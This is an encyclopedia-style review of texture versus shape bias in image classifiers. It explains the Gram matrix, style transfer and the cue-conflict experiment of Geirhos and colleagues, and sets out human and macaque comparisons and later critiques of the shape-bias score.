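# Texture bias and shape bias in convolutional networks and vision transformers

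## Shape, texture and how image classifiers use them

Texture bias is the tendency of an image classifier to name an object by its surface pattern, such as fur or scales, when that pattern and the object's shape suggest different classes. Shape bias is the tendency to go by shape instead, as people do. The contrast became a research topic of its own after *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reported that standard networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin an elephant. Much of the debate since then has been about what "shape" and "texture" mean and what a given experiment measures.

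### From pixels to a class

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The version used in most of this research has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million images (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). The classes are often narrow, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". A classifier takes the pixels of one picture and outputs a score for each class, with the 1,000 scores adding up to 1. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps to reduce its error on labelled pictures. Researchers then measure how often the right class ranks first on new pictures (top-1 accuracy) or among the first five (top-5 accuracy). ResNet-50, the network used in many experiments on texture bias, reaches about 76% top-1 and 93% top-5 accuracy. Training doesn't require the network to use shape, because any pattern that separates the classes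 lowers the error.

A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters, which are grids of learned weights, at every position of the image and combines their outputs over many layers. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by its weights, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. The results for all positions form a feature map, which shows where the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, so its patterns are combinations of simpler ones. Between some layers, pooling reduces each small neighbourhood to its largest or average response. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts but discards some information about exact position.

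The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input image that can affect its response. In VGG-19, a CNN with 3 × 3 filters and 2 × 2 pooling, a first-layer unit covers 3 pixels across. A second layer of filters increases this to 5, and a pooling step to 6. After pooling, neighbouring positions are two pixels apart in the original image, so a unit in the next layer covers 10. At the last pooling layer, a unit covers 268 pixels, more than the 224-pixel width of the images. Units near the top of a CNN therefore get input from the entire image, but whether their responses depend on how its distant parts are arranged depends on training.

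The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Dosovitskiy and colleagues, omits most of this machinery. It typically cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a second, learned list, the position embedding, that marks the patch's place in the image. The results pass through layers of attention. Each layer computes a similarity score between every patch and every other, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and replaces each patch's numbers with a weighted average of numbers computed from all the patches.

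Opposite corners of a picture can therefore influence one another in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reached in practice, a quantity they compare to receptive field size. Some attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer) spanned most of the image even in the lowest layers, while others stayed local. However, a ViT starts with almost no information about which patches are neighbours and must learn this from data. When trained on ImageNet alone, without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below comparable ResNets, and they pulled ahead only with much larger training sets. The architecture makes it possible for a ViT to favour the whole object over its surface, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

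### What counts as texture and what counts as shape

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region with "spatially stationary statistics", a definition they take from *Texture and art with deep neural networks*, a 2017 review by Gatys, Ecker and Bethge. Roughly, this means that a small window placed anywhere in the region will contain about the same mix of colours and edge angles, occurring together about as often. Grass, gravel and fur are examples. A silhouette is the bounding contour of an object in two dimensions. Geirhos and colleagues use "object shape" more broadly, to mean all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline, such as the edge of a cat's foreleg against its chest.

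Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's contours and parts, including its outline. Local shape consists of contour fragments and small parts that one can recognise without knowing where they sit in the whole. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) draws much the same distinction, separating the spatial relations among an object's parts from local edge segments and their relations.

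*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses different definitions. It equates global shape with the outline and local shape with the parts, and it counts repetitive patterns, rapid local variation and fine surface detail as texture. A single scratch on a car door is texture under this definition but not under the stationarity definition, because it occurs in only one place. Two groups can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about "texture" because they define it differently.

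Even with one definition fixed, some objects are hard to sort into shape or texture. A single bottle is not a texture, because a window on its neck and a window on its label give different measurements. A wall of a few hundred bottles is a texture, even though it is made of shapes, because measurements from a window several bottles wide hardly change from place to place. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of this kind as texture images for some man-made classes, including bottles. A network that classifies such a picture as "bottle" may be responding to the sheen of glass or to the outline of one small bottle, and we can't tell which from its output alone.

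A bicycle wheel does not count as a texture, even though its spokes repeat all the way round. The spokes change direction with position and converge on the hub, so the pattern inside a window depends on where the window lies. Whether a shape is "local" or "global" also depends on the object in question. The ring is the global shape of a wheel but a local shape of a bicycle, whose global shape includes two such rings a certain distance apart with a frame between them.

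A leopard's coat is close to an ideal texture, but it is only roughly stationary because the markings on the head and legs differ from the rosettes on the flank. The coat is also full of local shape, since every spot has a contour. Someone who recognises a leopard from a small patch of flank has therefore used both texture and local shape.

Keyboards are the hardest of these objects to separate into shape and texture. Their rows of near-identical keys form a repeating texture, but the keys are also the object's inner contours. Without them, a keyboard is a plain slab with an outline that could also be a plank's, so removing its texture removes most of its shape. This is a practical problem for the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, because keyboard is one of their 16 classes.

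### Style transfer and the Gram matrix

Experiments that set shape against texture need images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Researchers usually make these images with style transfer, which *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced to repaint photographs in the style of famous paintings. Style transfer uses a numerical description of texture that *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) had introduced a few months earlier.

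They pass an image through VGG-19 and, at a chosen layer *l*, record the response $F^l_{ik}$ of each filter *i* at each position *k*. For every pair of filters *i* and *j* they multiply the two responses position by position and add up the products:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik} F^l_{jk}$$

The resulting table of numbers is the Gram matrix. Suppose that a layer has only two filters, one for vertical edges and one for orange patches, and four positions. The edge filter gives the responses (1, 0, 2, 0) and the orange filter gives (1, 0, 1, 0). Then

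- $G_{11} = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$,
- $G_{22} = 1^2 + 1^2 = 2$,
- $G_{12} = 1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 1 = 3$.

Rearranging the picture so that the edge responses become (0, 2, 0, 1) and the orange responses become (0, 1, 0, 1) leaves all three numbers unchanged. If the edges stay in their original positions and only the orange patches move, to (0, 1, 0, 1), then $G_{12}$ drops to 0. The Gram matrix records which features occur together and how strongly, but not where they occur.

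This does not remove all shape, because shapes that fit inside a filter's receptive field survive. When Gatys and colleagues rebuilt an ordinary photograph from its Gram matrices, the result kept local structure but lost the global arrangement, and larger pieces stayed intact when they included higher layers. A "texture" in this technical sense therefore includes local shape. It can also miss things that people would call texture. The method sometimes failed on very regular man-made structures such as brick walls, and rows of keys seem to be a similar case.

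*Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters* (2016) reports good textures from a single layer of random filters. Gatys and colleagues had believed that trained filters were essential, because VGG-19 with random weights produced no usable textures. Success at reproducing textures is therefore poor evidence about what a network has learned. The Gram matrix is still used to describe texture, and *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) computes it for a range of CNNs.

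Style transfer adds a second ingredient, content, which is simply the set of responses in a deep layer with their positions kept. The procedure starts from white noise and changes the pixels step by step so as to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{content}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

The content term is the squared difference between the deep responses of the new image and those of the photograph. The style term is the squared difference between the Gram matrices of the new image and those of the painting, over several layers. α and β weight the two terms, and the published pictures used α/β ratios of 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 10,000. Gatys and colleagues concede that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled". Usually no image matches both the photograph's content and the painting's style exactly, so each hybrid is a compromise, and the choice of weights determines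 how much of each source remains visible.

### Two accounts of what CNNs do

Before 2018, researchers had two accounts of how CNNs recognize objects but rarely discussed them together. Geirhos and colleagues named them the shape hypothesis and the texture hypothesis.

According to the shape hypothesis, a CNN combines edges into larger and larger shapes until they form the object. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a *Nature* review of deep learning, described a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects arrangements of edges, a third that may combine these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of parts. Kriegeskorte (2015), writing for vision scientists, wrote that the network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".

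Geirhos and colleagues quote that line as a statement of the shape hypothesis but omit the next sentence, where Kriegeskorte explains that by shape he means features of any complexity defined by luminance or colour. A leopard's spots count as shape under that definition, which brings the shape hypothesis much closer to the texture hypothesis. He also cautioned that the well-known pictures of what single units respond to show units that researchers had picked for looking interpretable.

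Better evidence came from Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They gave three CNNs drawings of 61 everyday objects. The networks named about 80 to 90% of the colour versions correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15% in greyscale and by a further 30% for silhouettes, but even silhouette accuracy was far above chance, though below human accuracy. Another test used nine invented shapes that differed in overall proportions and in character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People judge the similarity of these shapes by character. Responses in the networks' upper layers grouped the shapes in the same way, while simpler models mostly tracked the raw pixels. These results show that CNNs can use shape, but not that they rely on it more than texture, because a black silhouette has no surface pattern to compete with the outline.

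The texture hypothesis holds that "object textures are more important than global object shapes" for recognition in CNNs. Some early support came from a side result in work on texture synthesis. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The Gram matrix discards the positions of all the features at that layer, but the classifier still reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.6% for the full network.

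That result shows that classification does not need the positions of these late features, but the features themselves could still encode shape. The receptive fields at the last pooling layer are wider than the image, so a single unit there could in principle respond to the layout of a whole object, and the Gram matrix would preserve its response. This objection is harder to make against networks confined to small patches of the image, which also do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues cite those networks too, along with findings that CNNs still classify pictures with scrambled global shape and do badly on sketches.

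Strictly speaking, the two bodies of evidence do not collide. A network may recognise silhouettes when it has nothing else, and texture may suffice for ImageNet, and neither fact settles which cue the network uses when both are present. The texture hypothesis, moreover, compares texture with *global* shape and says nothing definite about local shape, which is where Burgert and colleagues later located the main dependence of CNNs. They also point out that a model may favour a cue in a conflict because it is more salient, while depending on a different cue in ordinary pictures. The phrase "shape bias" has come to cover five distinct things:

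- *Cue preference* is which cue decides the answer when two cues point to different classes, and its usual measure, the shape-bias score, is the number of shape-class answers divided by the sum of shape-class and texture-class answers.
- *Cue sensitivity* is how well a model recognises a class from one cue shown alone, as with the silhouettes of Kubilius and colleagues.
- *Feature reliance* is how much accuracy on ordinary images falls when an experimenter removes one kind of information.
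- *Encoded shape information* is whatever a researcher can read out about shape from a network's internal activations, whether or not the network's answers use it.
- *Word-learning shape bias* is the tendency of children and adults to extend a new noun to objects of the same shape.

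## Preference when shape and texture disagree: the cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether shape or texture determines how an image is classified when the two conflict. They made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, and had people and four CNNs assign a single label to each image. Many later studies of shape bias reuse these images.

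### Making the images

The experiment started from two small sets of images. The first has 160 colour photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Five of the categories are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six are other man-made objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The second has 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures are mostly close-ups of skin or fur, while those for man-made objects tend to show many copies of the object, like the wall of bottles described earlier.

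Geirhos and colleagues replaced any of these pictures that at least one of the four networks (AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet) misclassified. If a network can't recognise a patch of elephant skin as "elephant", its failure to call a cat covered in that skin an elephant is no evidence that it prefers shape. The networks' near-perfect accuracy on the original pictures is therefore a result of this screening, but people's near-perfect accuracy is a finding.

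Geirhos and colleagues then ran style transfer with an object photograph as the content and a texture image as the style. Pairing all 160 photographs with all 48 textures would give 7,680 hybrids, too many for one person to see in one sitting. They made 1,280, five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category, drawing the object and the texture at random from their categories. Sixteen combinations pair a category with itself, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture. The analysis leaves out the 80 images from these combinations because their shape and texture don't conflict.

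The remaining 1,200 images include 75 for each shape category and 75 for each texture category. Because of this balance, a tendency to favor certain answers regardless of the image can't by itself produce a shape bias or a texture bias. For example, a network that always answered "dog" would match the shape on 75 images and the texture on another 75, so it would show no preference for either cue.

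### From 1,000 classes to 16

People shown a German shepherd usually say "dog", but ImageNet has over a hundred separate classes for dog breeds. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had already devised a way to compare people's answers with a network's. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, to sort a subset of the ImageNet classes into the 16 everyday categories. They then added up the probabilities that the network gave to the classes in each category and took the category with the highest sum as the network's answer.

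Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Indian elephant", 0.20 to "tabby cat" and 0.15 to "Persian cat", and the rest to classes outside the 16 categories. Its top class is "Indian elephant", but its answer in the experiment is "cat", because the two cat classes sum to 0.35.

Probability given to classes outside the 16 categories has no effect on the answer. For the image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant" and 26.4% to "indri", a kind of lemur. None of the 16 categories includes lemurs, so the 26.4% is ignored. The same network gave 71.1% to "tabby cat" for the original cat photograph and 81.4% to "Indian elephant" for the elephant skin alone. Neither the networks nor the people in the experiment could answer "none of these".

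### The human trials

Ten people aged 20 to 29 saw all 1,280 hybrids. On each trial they looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then briefly at the hybrid, then at a patch of noise for 200 milliseconds. They then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons in a 4 × 4 grid. The instructions were to click the category they saw, to guess if unsure, and not to think of any answer as right or wrong. Beforehand they practised on 320 ordinary photographs, with a beep after each wrong answer.

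In the main text, Geirhos and colleagues say the hybrid stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, but in the appendix they say 200. The shorter figure is probably right. In the appendix, the stages of a trial total 2,200 milliseconds, and 1,280 trials of that length take 47 minutes, which matches the session length given there. At 300 milliseconds, the session would have taken 49 minutes. The experiment also follows the procedure of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, where the exposure was 200 milliseconds.

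The short exposure and the noise are meant to make the comparison fairer. CNNs process a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, whereas later areas of the human visual system also send signals back to earlier ones. Showing noise right after the picture limits that feedback as far as a behavioural experiment can. The human results therefore describe recognition at a glance, using pictures less than six centimetres wide seen from about a metre away. People with time to study the surface might answer differently.

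*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) points out that the icons depicted the categories by shape, which may have biased people towards shape answers.

### The shape-bias score

Each answer to a conflict image matches the image's shape category, its texture category or neither. The shape-bias score is the share of answers that match the shape category, after excluding those that match neither.

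If a network gives 180 shape answers, 620 texture answers and 400 answers that match neither, its shape bias is 180 / (180 + 620) = 22.5%. The calculation excludes the 400 other answers, a third of the 1,200. A network with 18 shape answers, 62 texture answers and 1,120 that match neither would also score 22.5%, although it recognised almost nothing. Random guessing gives 50% on average, because a guess is equally likely to match the shape or the texture category.

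Many answers match neither the shape nor the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained their own ResNet-50 and tested it on the same 1,200 images. It gave the shape category for 11.7% of them, the texture category for 48.4%, and neither for about 40%. Its shape-bias score, which leaves those last answers out, was 19.5%.

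### What people and networks answered

People gave the shape category in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue. For the networks, the figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four networks favoured texture, but AlexNet's answers were not far from an even split, while VGG-16 chose texture about five times as often as shape. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the hybrids were hard for both people and networks to recognise, so the human figure, like those for the networks, leaves out a substantial number of answers that matched neither cue.

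A very deep network (ResNet-152), a densely connected one (DenseNet-121) and a very compact one (SqueezeNet) showed the same bias towards texture. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs, also showed it, so the bias isn't limited to networks trained on ImageNet.

The exact scores are less stable than the direction of the preference. The published AlexNet and VGG-16 scores come from versions built with Caffe, an older software library. According to the supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues later reported much lower scores for versions built with PyTorch, a newer library. The table lists these scores beside those of the networks that Hermann and colleagues trained with standard random cropping, for which the separate counts are available.

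| Network | Published score | PyTorch version | Retrained: shape answers | Retrained: texture answers | Retrained: neither | Retrained: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 25.3% | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | – | – | – | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |

AlexNet's published score is over 17 percentage points higher than its PyTorch version's, a larger gap than that between the published scores of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. A difference of a few points between two architectures therefore means little unless they were trained in the same way. The main contrast, between networks and people, still holds because every version of every network in the table scores below 50% and people score far above it.

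### Tests without a conflict

Before the conflict test, Geirhos and colleagues tried the simpler approach of removing cues. They converted the 160 object photographs to greyscale, to black silhouettes on white, and to line drawings made with the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness. They had to check the silhouettes by hand because software couldn't determine which gaps to fill, such as those in a car wheel, and which to keep, such as the hole in a doughnut.

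Converting the pictures to greyscale made little difference to how well people or networks recognised them, so neither can be relying mainly on colour. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge drawings, as we would expect if the networks needed texture.

Networks would also produce this result if they simply did badly on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A silhouette lacks shading and colour as well as texture, and hardly any ImageNet photographs look like one. Such a change in the overall statistics of the images between training and testing is called a domain shift, and it can ruin a network's performance whichever cues remain.

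The effect can be severe. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports that a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance on pictures with uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. A missing shape or texture cue can hardly explain the failure, since the network had learned to recognise objects through very similar noise. Poor accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings is therefore weak evidence for a texture preference.

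A conflict image partly avoids the problem because it contains both cues, and the test measures which one determines the network's answer. If the strange image merely disrupted classification, the answers should match neither cue, or match both equally often. Geirhos and colleagues describe the hybrids as having natural image statistics. That seems generous, since style transfer leaves them looking unlike photographs and may damage one cue more than the other. Style transfer also relies on the features of an ImageNet-trained CNN, so the test images are not fully independent of the kind of network being tested, as Hermann and colleagues note.

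### Changing the instructions and the images

To test whether people answered by shape only because they took that to be the task, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same hybrids to two new groups of ten. They told one group to ignore the textures and click the shape category, and its answers were almost the same as those given under neutral instructions. They told the other group to ignore the shapes and click the texture category. This group still leaned substantially towards shape, and its median response time rose from 828 to 942 milliseconds.

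Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people use shape by default and find it extremely hard to ignore. But a reanalysis of the same data in the supplement to *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* suggests that people may have had trouble identifying the textures. When they were trying to name the texture, they were right on only 14.2% of trials, compared with the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 categories. Shape may have interfered with a texture they could see clearly, or the texture may have been too hard to identify after it was transferred onto another object and shown for a fifth of a second.

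The second explanation remains possible even though people recognised almost all of the original texture images, because those were clean pictures and the hybrids aren't. If it is right, part of the 95.9% reflects what people could see rather than what they preferred. The networks had no such trouble with the textures, since the retrained ResNet-50's answers matched the texture on nearly half of the images.

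In another control, Geirhos and colleagues replaced style transfer with a cruder method. They cropped the texture images to the shapes of the silhouettes, which produced, for example, the outline of a car filled with another category's texture on a white background. They rotated each of the 48 textures by ten different angles for variety. None of the 32 participants saw the same silhouette twice.

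People again favoured shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than before, so the strength of that preference depends partly on how the experimenter combines the two cues. In these pictures, the texture no longer spills into the background, the outline is crisp, and the object's inner contours are gone, so any of these changes could have contributed. The later tests in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* suggest that the background matters, because shape bias rose in every model as the background texture became less salient.

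Geirhos and colleagues warn that the filled silhouettes are harder to interpret because they don't cleanly separate shape from texture. A car outline filled with bottles, for instance, still contains whole bottle shapes.

### How far the result reaches

When an ImageNet-trained CNN gives one of these hybrids a label that matches either its shape or its texture, the label usually matches the texture. People who see the same hybrids briefly and pick from the same 16 categories nearly always choose the label that matches the shape. This difference is large and persists when the instructions change, although its size depends on the images.

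Geirhos and colleagues go further and conclude that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures". This claim about recognition in general assumes that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict is also the one it depends on when they don't. Burgert and colleagues reject that assumption. A network might recognise bicycles in photographs mainly by their frames and wheels and still classify a bicycle image as "elephant" when elephant skin texture covers the whole image.

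Even with a competing texture all over the image, ResNet-50 chose the shape category in more than a fifth of the answers that count towards its score, so the results do not show that the networks are unable to use shape.

The result is also harder to interpret when the texture is made of many small objects. A network that labels a bear covered in clocks as "clock" may be classifying the image by the many small clock shapes rather than the one large bear shape. Results for fur and skin fit the usual description of a conflict between texture and shape much better.

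### Children and macaques

Children also prefer shape. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) tested children on images with the same kind of conflict and found no evidence that their strategy changes with age. Their answers resembled those of adults, not those of the networks.

Macaques complicate any simple contrast between brains and networks. Neuroscientists often use them as a model of human vision because they can record from individual neurons in macaques. In a conference abstract, *Revisiting shape versus texture bias in primate vision*, Zaidi and Kar (2024) trained two rhesus macaques to choose between two objects, using photographs from ten COCO categories. They then tested the animals on the images of Geirhos and colleagues.

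When shape and texture agreed, the macaques chose correctly on 80 to 89% of trials, depending on the shape. When the two cues disagreed, accuracy varied widely between pairings and fell to 14% for elephant shapes with chair texture. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which suggests that the texture was guiding their choices. Zaidi and Kar conclude that macaques' use of shape depends on the context and is less robust than people's.

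The evidence is weak because it comes from only two animals, which chose between two options where people had sixteen. The 14% comes from a single pairing, singled out because the drop was so sharp, so it can't be used as a shape-bias score. Still, the result makes it risky to treat a strong shape preference as a general property of primate vision.

Zaidi and Kar also compared the animals' errors with activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The pattern of confusions on conflict images matched the neural activity with a consistency of 0.36, which they describe as significant alignment.

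The later paper *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings of macaque IT responses to a new set of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The neurons carried information about both cues, but texture was easier to decode. When the researchers used the neural responses to decide which of two images matched a sample, the responses grouped images by texture rather than shape, about as strongly as artificial networks did. These are neural responses, not the animals' own choices. If the same is true of people, the human preference for shape must arise from further processing, perhaps after IT.

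*Parallel and Integrated Processing of Shape and Texture in Primate Inferotemporal cortex* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the middle part of macaque inferotemporal cortex, one population of neurons responded more strongly to animal textures such as fur, and another to animal shapes. Further forward, this separation disappeared, and neurons responded to a combination of the two.

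## What the cue-conflict score leaves out: cue quality, balance and sensitivity

ResNet-50's shape-bias score of 22% is a ratio of answers to 1,200 artificial pictures. To get from there to the claim that ResNet-50 is biased towards texture, we have to assume that

1. each picture carries its shape and its texture as separate cues,
2. the two cues are equally strong,
3. people and networks can recognise both,
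4. the ratio reflects how well a network uses each cue, and
5. the answer among 16 categories is the network's real answer.

Burgert and colleagues challenge the first two assumptions, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) challenge all five in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. None of the five holds completely, but some failures matter much more than others.

### Do the images keep shape and texture apart?

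Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in a cue-conflict image also contains colour and local shape, including contours and pieces of outline. Their examples include a boat with chair texture, which raises the same problem as the bear covered in clocks.

Kim and colleagues tested for this leak statistically. They measured how accurately networks recognise each category from silhouettes (global shape) and from edge drawings (local shape), then compared the results with accuracy on the same categories in the hybrids. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, accuracy on the hybrids' shapes should correlate with accuracy on both kinds of picture, and accuracy on their textures with neither. Instead, shape accuracy correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not the silhouettes, and texture accuracy correlated noticeably with accuracy on the shape-only pictures.

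The correlations are only suggestive, because some categories may be easy for networks in any form, and that alone would make texture accuracy and shape accuracy rise together. The pictures are better evidence, since small round clocks are visible in a clock texture.

Geirhos and colleagues can reply that their claim contrasts texture with *global* shape, so it is compatible with a bottle contour inside a bottle texture. But that contour contradicts the popular version of the claim, that CNNs rely on surface pattern and ignore all kinds of shape.

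### Texture in the background

Style transfer covers the whole picture with texture, including the white area around the object. Burgert and colleagues argue that this biases the test toward texture, because CNNs add up local evidence from all positions, and evidence for the texture class is everywhere while evidence for the shape class is only where the object is. Kim and colleagues add that style transfer doesn't let the experimenter control how shape and texture are mixed. They show a keyboard with elephant texture and a bear with clock texture in which the original object has almost vanished.

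In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake had already measured the effect of the background by fading it out. They placed a white mask over everything outside the object and increased the mask's opacity in equal steps, from fully transparent to fully opaque, until only the object, such as a textured cat, remained on a plain white background.

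They also replaced the naming task with a comparison of three images: an anchor, a shape match that shares only the anchor's shape, and a texture match that shares only its texture. The researchers passed each image through the network and recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer. They then computed the cosine similarity between the anchor's activations and those of each match, which is highest when the two activation vectors point in the same direction. If the anchor was more similar to the shape match, they counted a shape decision, and otherwise a texture decision. They therefore never had to drop a trial for matching neither cue.

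With the background texture fully visible, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape on 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose shape slightly more often than texture, and the vision transformers chose shape on 70 to 80% of trials. The supervised networks showed a very similar pattern when Tartaglini and colleagues used the original naming procedure, so the change of task doesn't explain the shift.

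Pixel overlap might explain some of the preference for shape. The anchor and the shape match had the same outline in the same place, and even a ResNet-50 with random weights favoured shape. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and scattered them around the image. Every model still made more shape decisions than texture decisions. But only outlines from the same source photograph counted as a shape match, so the networks never had to treat two different cats as the same shape.

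Shape bias was lower overall when the researchers filled 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 unfamiliar textures. For most models it also fell as the shapes got larger, until some favoured texture, possibly because a larger shape shows more of the texture inside it.

The filled silhouettes of Geirhos and colleagues partly answer the complaint about backgrounds. They also sit on plain white, and the CNNs still preferred texture, though less strongly. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to contours inside the outline. Their masked hybrids keep any inner contours that survived style transfer, but the filled silhouettes don't. The background clearly accounts for some of the texture preference in the original test, but these experiments don't give a single figure for how much.

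### Can people and networks recognise both cues?

Geirhos and colleagues screened their source images before style transfer, so a patch of elephant skin that every network recognises may be unrecognisable once it follows the contours of a bottle.

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They mostly agreed with one another about the shape but often disagreed about the texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

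This supports the suspicion that people's shape-bias score of 95.9% partly reflects what they could see. Burgert and colleagues also repeat the objection that the silhouettes on the answer buttons may have biased people towards shape.

The controls with different instructions don't settle this, because the icons on the buttons could have made shape people's default. Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead of icons in their own human experiment, but they removed cues from photographs rather than setting them against each other. The effect of the icons on the 95.9% figure therefore remains unmeasured.

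Neither problem explains why networks favor texture, because networks are not shown icons and their answers match the texture more often than the shape. Kim and colleagues report that, across ImageNet-trained CNNs, the top answer among all 1,000 labels matched the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21%.

They present these figures as evidence that the cues are hard to recognise, but the gap between the two figures can't support that. A network has only one top answer per image, so one biased towards texture will score badly on shape even if it could recognise the shape well. The total is more informative. About three quarters of the top answers matched neither cue, which makes the test a weak basis for judging whether a network is biased towards shape or texture.

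### What the ratio hides

The shape-bias score leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a weak network and a strong one can get the same score. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network that gives the shape's class on 8% of images and the texture's class on 2% scores 80%, as does a network that gives the shape's class on 80% and the texture's class on 20%.

The ratio is even more misleading as a measure of progress. Suppose a network gives the shape category on 20% of images and the texture category on 60%, for a score of 25%. After a new kind of training, its texture answers drop to 20% and its shape answers stay at 20%. The score doubles to 50% because the network has become worse at recognising textures, even though it recognises no more shapes than before.

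The cue-conflict score leaves out what fraction of all answers matched either the shape or the texture. Geirhos and colleagues report this fraction for each category in small bars beside their main chart.

### Sixteen answers or a thousand

The experiment ignores labels outside its 16 categories, so a wrong answer can count as a shape or texture answer. Kim and colleagues object that a network gets credit for shape even when its top label for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and "cat" comes second.

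Kim and colleagues report that restricting the answers raises average CNN accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. The restricted accuracies imply a shape-bias score of 40%, but the restricted scores in their table of 14 CNNs average about 20%. The restriction surely inflates accuracy, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Their table also provides good evidence for the original result. Switching from the restricted answers to all 1,000 labels lowers AlexNet's shape score from 26% to 20%, VGG-16's from 11% to 10% and ResNet-50's from 22% to just under 20%, so using only 16 categories slightly understates these networks' preference for texture. InceptionV3 is an exception, moving from an even split to 56% shape.

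### Resisting texture without using global shape

*Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) challenges another assumption, that a high score means the network relies on the object's global shape. Researchers tend to interpret shape answers this way, but the interpretation holds only if texture and global shape are the only cues the network could use. A network could also ignore the texture and recognise an owl by its eye.

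Wen and colleagues built the Disrupted Structure Testbench (DiST) from 2,400 ImageNet photographs to measure sensitivity to global arrangement directly. They made two scrambled versions of each photograph by adjusting random noise until its Gram matrices matched the photograph's, which keeps the local features and randomises their layout. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three pictures, and the right answer is the intact photograph.

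The networks make this choice without any labels. For each of the three images, the researchers average the cosine distance between its final-layer features and those of the other two. The image with the largest average distance is the network's choice. The 32 human participants saw the three images for 800 milliseconds, had another 1,200 milliseconds to respond, and were told only to choose the most different one.

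People picked the photograph on 85.5% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. A standard ResNet-50 did so on 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet with each picture repainted in the style of a random painting, did so on only 52.6%, although it had the highest shape-bias score of the models compared. Training on Stylized-ImageNet does not seem to make a network more sensitive to global arrangement.

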